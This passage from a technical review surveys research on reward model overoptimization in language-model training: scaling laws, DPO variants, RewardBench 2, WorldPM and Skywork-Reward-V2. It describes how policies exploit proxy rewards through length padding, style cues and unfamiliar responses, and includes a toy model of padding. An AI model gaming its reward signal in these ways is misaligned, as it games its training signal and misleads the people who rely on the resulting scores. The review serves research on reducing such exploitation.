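| Reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 20.1 | 1.79 |

In the best-of-N example, this moves the peak from about 1,400 samples to about 47,000. Small changes in γ can therefore greatly change how much optimisation a reward model withstands.

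Larger proxy reward models had a smaller γ under both methods, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. Under reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every proxy, so the fitted curves give the same gold reward for all sizes at a divergence of 1, where log *d* is zero. Larger proxies give a higher gold reward only under stronger optimisation.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

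Results for single prompts are much less regular. In one example, the prompt is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, and the proxy has 12 million parameters. At N = 10, the proxy picked the right answer, "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. At N = 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes with a gold reward of −0.34. At N = 30,000, it picked a muddled sentence about potholes with a gold reward of 0.55, higher than that of the right answer. The experiment counts such mistakes by the gold model as real quality.

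### Why overconfidence can't explain the decline

Gao and colleagues call their error-free labels miscalibrated because the labels leave out how confident the gold model was. After the experiments, they corrected for this by rescaling each proxy's scores to fit a validation set of soft labels. This changed the units of the proxy scores but not the responses the optimisers had already produced.

Best-of-N depends only on how the scores rank responses, and nearly all the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty for inflated scores to outweigh. Gold reward still rose and then fell under both methods, so the proxies must have ranked some bad responses too highly, and overconfidence alone can't explain the decline.

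Clean labels evidently don't prevent such ranking errors, though without a noisy condition the experiment can't show whether they contribute to them.

When Gao and colleagues did add a KL penalty, it worked like stopping training early, as the earlier calculation about β suggests. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

Policy size made surprisingly little difference. A policy of 6 billion parameters started out better than one of 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the difference between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. Two sizes are limited evidence, but they suggest that exploitability depends more on the reward model than on the policy.

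### More comparisons and equal validation loss

Adding comparisons also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though α and γ changed less regularly than they did with model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger models improved faster beyond that threshold but didn't need many fewer comparisons to reach it.

Training on new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, and four passes gave 0.684, compared with 0.693 for a model that guesses. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons takes the same number of training steps as those four passes, but it lowered the loss to 0.655 and clearly improved gold reward.

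Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust, regardless of their size and training data. They compared validation loss with gold reward at N = 1,000 and found what they call weak evidence for this. The hypothesis can apply only to losses measured on the same test pairs, because a model can achieve a low loss on easy pairs by relying on a crude cue. The ensemble experiments by Coste and colleagues are also evidence against it.

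Adding clean comparisons raises the best achievable gold reward slowly, roughly as the square root of log *M* in the experiments by Aouad and colleagues.

### Larger models in direct preference optimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. They trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using seven values of β for each of three losses. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

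Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With a weak KL constraint, the models usually did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The curve Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning also described these win rates well, although a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well.

The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and began to decline almost immediately. The largest was less prone to overoptimization, and showed little or none with IPO, a squared loss that sets a finite target for each predicted gap. This supports the argument that unlimited gaps do harm when the policy is trained directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. But the third loss, SLiC, behaved much like DPO, even though its hinge also stops widening the gap at a fixed size. One difference is that IPO penalises gaps that exceed its target.

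Rafailov and colleagues also found that length alone explained much more of the variation in implicit reward, the score that DPO assigns through the policy's probabilities, for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger two. Length also explained more when a strong KL constraint kept the model close to its starting point. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity, or limited freedom to change, relies on simple features. Adding a penalty on length changed the relation between win rate and divergence but didn't stop the decline, so length wasn't the only weakness.

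Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implicit reward poorly predicted the win rate. One reason is the problem already noted with IPO, that a loss on pairs constrains only the ratio between two probabilities. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data compare only the first two, with each preferred once. The DPO loss is lowest when those two are equally likely, whether each has 50% probability or both have almost none and the third has the rest. In small artificial experiments with a single clean preference, training with any of the three losses moved substantial probability to responses outside the data.

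Adding ties can teach a reward model to ignore a feature that only one of the two tied responses has, but it can't directly determine how the model scores a response that appears in no pair.

### Higher accuracy with no better policy

If size and data mainly improve accuracy, we also need to know how much accuracy helps a trained policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models with PPO, always starting from the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Its benchmark usually asks a reward model to pick the one correct response out of four. The table compares benchmark scores with the trained policy's average result on ordinary tasks and with results from best-of-16 sampling.

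| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine that match the policy and its prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three trained on flipped labels | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on a different language model | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two trained only on other kinds of prompt | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The starting policy scored 54.1. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 improved it by about the same amount, as long as they matched the policy. A change to the preference data could therefore raise accuracy a lot without improving the policy. The reward models trained on flipped labels did much worse. But the worst of them scored far below chance and must have learned mostly reversed preferences, so these results are weak evidence about the effects of moderate noise.

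The reward models built on a different language model from the policy's did best on the benchmark and in best-of-16 sampling, but PPO with them barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a smaller KL coefficient and again found little improvement. PPO may have moved the policy towards unfamiliar responses that the reward model scores inaccurately, or the scores may have varied too little for this policy to learn from them.

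The PPO results can't distinguish these explanations because each result comes from the best checkpoint of its run. This hides any later decline, so two reward models that appear equally good here might differ greatly in exploitability.

### Learning from 15 million forum votes

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. In each pair, the answer with more net votes was labelled as preferred. On tests with deliberately flawed responses, such as well-written but off-topic answers, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. On tests of correctness, only the largest model improved throughout. The 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't generalise to any of these tests, and the 7-billion-parameter model got worse on some of the harder ones.

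In their training records, the reward models' predictions correlated with answer length more strongly than the votes did, though voters also tended to prefer longer answers. This gap shrank with more data and larger models. Very early in training, the model ranked 82% of pairs correctly when the preferred answer was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. Accuracy then stayed about the same on pairs where the longer answer was preferred and kept rising on the others.

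This resembles the growth of the weights in the two-feature model. It also shows that counterexamples are useful, because the model could still learn from the pairs with a shorter preferred answer after it had picked up the cue.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether pairs with a larger difference in votes make better training data. They trained separate reward models on four ranges of vote difference.

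| Difference in net votes | Human preferences | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 63.1% | 79.9% | 75.2% |
| 3–5 | 62.6% | 84.2% | 73.6% |
| 6–10 | 62.3% | 85.5% | 73.2% |
| 11 or more | 62.5% | 85.2% | 71.1% |

They conclude that the difference in votes has no significant effect. But the two right-hand columns move in opposite directions, so wide differences may help with some kinds of judgement and hurt others. Votes are also a rough measure of quality, since they depend on how many people saw each answer. If wider differences make the pairs both easier and cleaner, that combination did not improve accuracy overall.

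When the researchers used the reward models to select the best of 256 responses, the models trained on more data selected shorter ones, and the 72-billion-parameter model selected shorter ones than the 7-billion-parameter model. They also used the 72-billion-parameter model as the starting point for a reward model trained on their own preference data. A policy trained against it with GRPO scored 64.5 on their coding test, compared with 56.6 without that starting point. These results show better selections and better policies at fixed amounts of optimisation, but not whether quality would peak with further optimisation.

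### Curating 26 million pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of clean data. It gathered 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. People checked a small share of the pairs using search engines and language models. Language models labelled more pairs by following similar human-checked examples, and reward models helped filter the rest.

The result is cleaner than the original data, but not clearly easier. Annotators discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which response was better and prioritized questions with objective answers, which probably made the data easier. But the early rounds also included a search for pairs like those the current reward model got wrong.

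In an earlier version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial dataset did not improve accuracy, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. Reversing the labels of discarded pairs and adding them back helped further, which implies that many of them had been mislabelled. More careful checking of similar samples also helped. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation raised the average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4, while labels from annotators with the full set of tools and guidelines raised it from 71.0 to 74.2.

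The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, whose hard pairs test for reliance on style, for reward models trained on the curated pairs.

| Base model | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 90.3% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 93.0% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 92.1% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 91.9% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 91.3% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 91.5% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 97.0% | 86.5% |

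Larger models relied much less on style, and all of them ranked more than half the hard pairs correctly. But INF-ORM, an earlier reward model with 70 billion parameters, ranked 54.0% of the hard pairs correctly, slightly less than the smallest model in the table. Size alone evidently doesn't remove a preference for style. The two 8-billion-parameter models differ by 16 points after training on the same pairs, so the pretrained model also has a large influence.

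This is strong evidence that clean labels need not make a reward model depend on crude cues. Liu and colleagues noticed the reverse in early experiments, where mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn spurious cues such as text format. They call this observation under-studied and give no figures for it.

They also came closer than *WorldPM* to measuring robustness. On five tests with known correct answers, they plotted performance as N increased in best-of-N sampling. Performance kept improving for every new reward model on every test, except for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They did not report matching curves for reward models trained on the uncurated pairs, so the contribution of cleaner labels remains unknown.

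They report only final scores for reinforcement learning. A fine-tuned Llama policy averaged 33.2 on four benchmarks before reinforcement learning. Training against an earlier 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model lowered the average to 31.6, while training against the new one raised it to 40.9. With the earlier model, the policy may have improved and then declined, or it may have learned the wrong preferences from the start.

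### When size makes up for narrow data

These results suggest that which pairs are easy depends on the reward model's capacity. A right and a wrong answer to a science question differ greatly in quality, but a small reward model may be unable to tell which is right. The pair is then hard for that model, and length may be the only cue it can use. Earlier experiments on pair selection showed the same dependence on capacity when models were trained on hard examples.

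A variation on the two-feature model shows how this affects exploitability. It uses the original clean pairs, in which the quality gap is 2 and the better response is longer 90% of the time. The reward model now estimates the quality gap with a normally distributed error, which is smaller for larger networks. With unlimited data, the best weights are as follows.

| Standard deviation of the error | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Pairs ranked correctly | Proxy reward for a unit of padding |
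|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.2 | 93% | +2.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.2 | 99% | +1.4 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 2.2 | almost 100% | −1.0 |

Each unit of padding again lowers quality by 0.2. Padding still raises the score from the first two reward models, even though the second ranks 99% of pairs correctly. More data of the same kind wouldn't change this, because their weights are already the best ones for predicting these labels. The third model has the same weight on length, but it detects quality well enough that padding doesn't raise the score.

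Easy pairs help a small model here. If the quality gap were 0.5 and the error 1, the weight on quality would be 1 instead of 4, and padding would be a more effective way to raise the reward. This assumes that length predicts the label equally well in easy and hard pairs. If it predicts the label less well in hard pairs, training on them could reduce the weight on length enough to offset the lower weight on quality.

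A larger reward model can make some judgements better and others worse. Malik and colleagues trained reward models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on the same combined preference data. One part of their benchmark tests whether a reward model gives equally correct answers similar scores and ranks them above wrong ones. The larger size raised scores on this test from 60.6 to 83.1 with one family of base models and from 76.4 to 88.3 with another. But scores for detecting off-topic answers fell from 88.9 to 77.8 with the first family and from 90.7 to 86.5 with the second.

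Neither a larger network nor more pairs from the same source provides comparisons between the new responses that appear during optimisation. A developer can collect those by pausing to label the policy's latest responses and training a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit of covering the same total distance $d$ in $k$ such rounds. Gold reward would increase by

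$$\gamma\, d \log k.$$

With the invented values α = 1 and γ = 0.5, a distance of 4 gives a gold reward of 1.2 if it is covered in one round and 4.0 if it is split across four. This estimate assumes that the coefficients are the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.
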